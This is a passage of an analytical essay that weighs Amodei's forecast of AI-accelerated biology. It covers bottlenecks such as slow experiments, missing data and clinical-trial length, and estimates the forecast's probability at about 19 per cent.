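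Economists ask how much an air force gains from one more pilot when it has run out of planes. Amodei wants people to ask the same about intelligence, and he lists five things that limit what more of it can add:

- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow;
- the need for data;
- intrinsic complexity, which makes some systems unpredictable;
- constraints from humans, including laws and habits;
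- the laws of physics.

His case for a tenfold speed-up rests on a small number of discoveries, roughly one a year, that he thinks drive more than half of progress in biology, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR and the technology behind mRNA vaccines. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the projects were cheap, and some of the discoveries came late. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

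These are good reasons to think more talent would help, but the delay with CRISPR is weaker evidence than it looks. Biologists spent part of those years doing experiments to find out what CRISPR does in bacteria. A cleverer scientist would probably have done the experiments sooner, but would still have had to do them.

McCarty argues in *Levers for Biological Progress* that slow experiments and poorly understood cells are the main obstacles. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week. Biologists still don't know what hundreds of genes do in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, and they often have to test a plant gene in it to find out whether the gene will work. One laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining its experiment.

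But McCarty's examples also show that some of these delays come from the method used. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, while a bacterium from a salt marsh in Georgia divides in under 10. An agent could switch organisms or automate the copying. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, lists delays of both kinds. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, which people could change, but some mouse experiments can't give a result until the mice have grown old.

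A lack of data is harder to overcome. Nielsen points out that even someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power couldn't deduce that human bodies use DNA, because that depends on accidents of evolution and had to be discovered by observation. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* adds that cancer researchers have nothing like the archive of protein structures used to train AlphaFold. They usually have to kill a tumour cell to find out what is inside it, so they can't watch the same cell evolve.

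Waiting times matter less if an agent can run many experiments at once. Suppose a typical project takes ten years, of which people spend four thinking and six waiting for cells, animals and patients. If AI makes the thinking a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over six years, but a thousand such projects run side by side would produce a thousand results in that time. Running projects in parallel doesn't help when each one needs the result of the one before, because two in a row would take over twelve years and miss the ten-year deadline. Amodei gives this dependence as a reason for expecting ten times the usual pace rather than a hundred. He thinks many, perhaps most, of the big discoveries don't depend on one another, and the forecast relies heavily on that judgement.

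### Could trials take a year?

The sharpest disagreement is about clinical trials. Amodei has said trials might take a year once AI designs better drugs. He argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so detecting their benefit takes a huge study. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that a drug's chance of passing a trial is distinct from how long the trial takes. Only about 10 per cent of drugs that enter trials succeed, and AI may well raise that figure. But osteoporosis shows that better candidates don't necessarily make trials faster. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs in a rat model that predicts the human response unusually well, and 83.7 per cent of the final large trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8 per cent for all diseases. Those trials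 still take three to five years, enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and cost $500 million to $1 billion, and only two candidates remain in late-stage development.

The osteoporosis trials are strong evidence against the idea that a high success rate makes trials short. They don't answer Amodei's point about drugs that work much better. For a trial with two equal groups and the usual tolerance for error, the number of fractures that researchers have to observe is roughly

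31 / (ln *r*)²,

where *r* is the fracture rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. A drug that prevents 30 per cent of fractures (*r* = 0.7) needs about 240 of them. One that prevents 80 per cent (*r* = 0.2) needs 12. If 2 per cent of untreated patients break a bone each year, an illustrative figure, the weaker drug needs nearly 5,000 people for three years and the stronger one about 1,000 people for one year.

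So Amodei's one-year trial is possible for a drug with a very large effect on something that happens soon. Doctors would still learn little about the drug's safety. If 500 people take it, a side effect that affects one in a thousand has about a 60 per cent chance of not appearing, and harm that takes five years to develop can't appear in a one-year trial. The COVID vaccine trials don't show that one year would be enough for slower diseases, because people were catching the virus every day, whereas a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's may have to wait years for healthy people to fall ill.

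Two years of news have provided little evidence for either side of this dispute. Transformer reported in 2026 that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market, and quoted Amodei's admission that AI companies haven't yet delivered on their big promises. But we would expect no such drug yet whether or not his forecast is right, because most drugs that the models of 2025 helped to design will still be in trials or waiting for them. A Moderna cancer vaccine that some people credited to AI in 2026 had entered trials in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

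Regulators could shorten some of these delays. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) asks them to prepare for treatments that "work really well out of the blue". The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) supports AI tools that produce better evidence, but says that a model's prediction is not evidence that a drug helps patients. The two positions are compatible as long as regulators speed up approval only after a treatment shows a large effect in actual patients.

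### A number for the forecast

We can put rough probabilities on the fivefold version, assuming powerful AI has arrived. They are illustrative, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it.

No known law of nature rules out curing most diseases, and doctors already cure some cancers and many infections, so *possible* gets 0.95. *Reachable* gets only 0.30, because clinical trials and experiments that depend on earlier results have to fit into ten years. *Found* gets 0.80, because millions of tireless experts would probably discover most of what ten years of such research could reveal. Multiplying the three gives the claim a probability of about 23 per cent.

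This breakdown is itself an analysis that may be wrong. If it has a 70 per cent chance of being sound, we need a fallback for the other 30. It is hard to name a whole science that has sped up fivefold for a decade. McCarty reports that the cost of reading a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, yet medicine as a whole didn't speed up by anything like that factor. With a fallback of 10 per cent, the answer is

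0.70 × 0.228 + 0.30 × 0.10 ≈ 19 per cent.

The table shows what happens when we change one number at a time and keep the rest.

| Illustrative number | Value used | Plausible range | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 0.95 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 17 to 20% |
| Reachable | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 8 to 35% |
| Found | 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.95 | 15 to 22% |
| Analysis is sound | 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 16 to 22% |
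| Fallback if it isn't | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.30 | 17 to 25% |

*Reachable* changes the answer most, and Amodei and his critics disagree about its value. A reader of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* asked how anyone could be confident that there are no ways around the bottlenecks. The estimate doesn't require that confidence, because a value of 0.30 already leaves a lot of room for workarounds. A reader of Asimov Press, which published Teslo's essay, replied that John von Neumann never discovered a drug, but his work on computers helped others discover many. That is a fair reason to raise the number somewhat, since new tools can shorten experiments, but those tools took decades to affect medicine.

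The probability depends on the claim's wording as much as on the evidence. If the claim required only the discoveries, not the trials, *reachable* might be 0.60 and the answer 35 per cent. If the claim named a calendar year, such as 2038, we would also multiply by the chance that powerful AI arrives by 2028. If that chance were even, the 19 per cent would fall to about 10 per cent.

Because the claim is about "most diseases", its probability also depends on how the chances of the individual cures are related. Suppose ten diseases each have a 30 per cent chance of a cure in time. If the chances are independent, the chance of curing at least six is only about 5 per cent. If one shared obstacle decides all ten, it is 30 per cent. A shared obstacle therefore makes it more likely that most of the ten diseases are cured, even though it makes it less likely that at least one of ten engines works.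 Slow trials are partly a shared obstacle, so faster trials would help with many diseases at once.

Clinical trials can be faster if they measure something that changes early, such as a substance in the blood, instead of waiting for patients to fall ill or die. Regulators first need proof that the early sign predicts the later outcome. For osteoporosis the obvious sign is bone density, and Teslo reports that getting it accepted took twelve years, largely because the data were scattered among many companies and nobody had much reason to pay for the work. An AI could do the statistics in an afternoon, but the companies would first have to agree to share their data.
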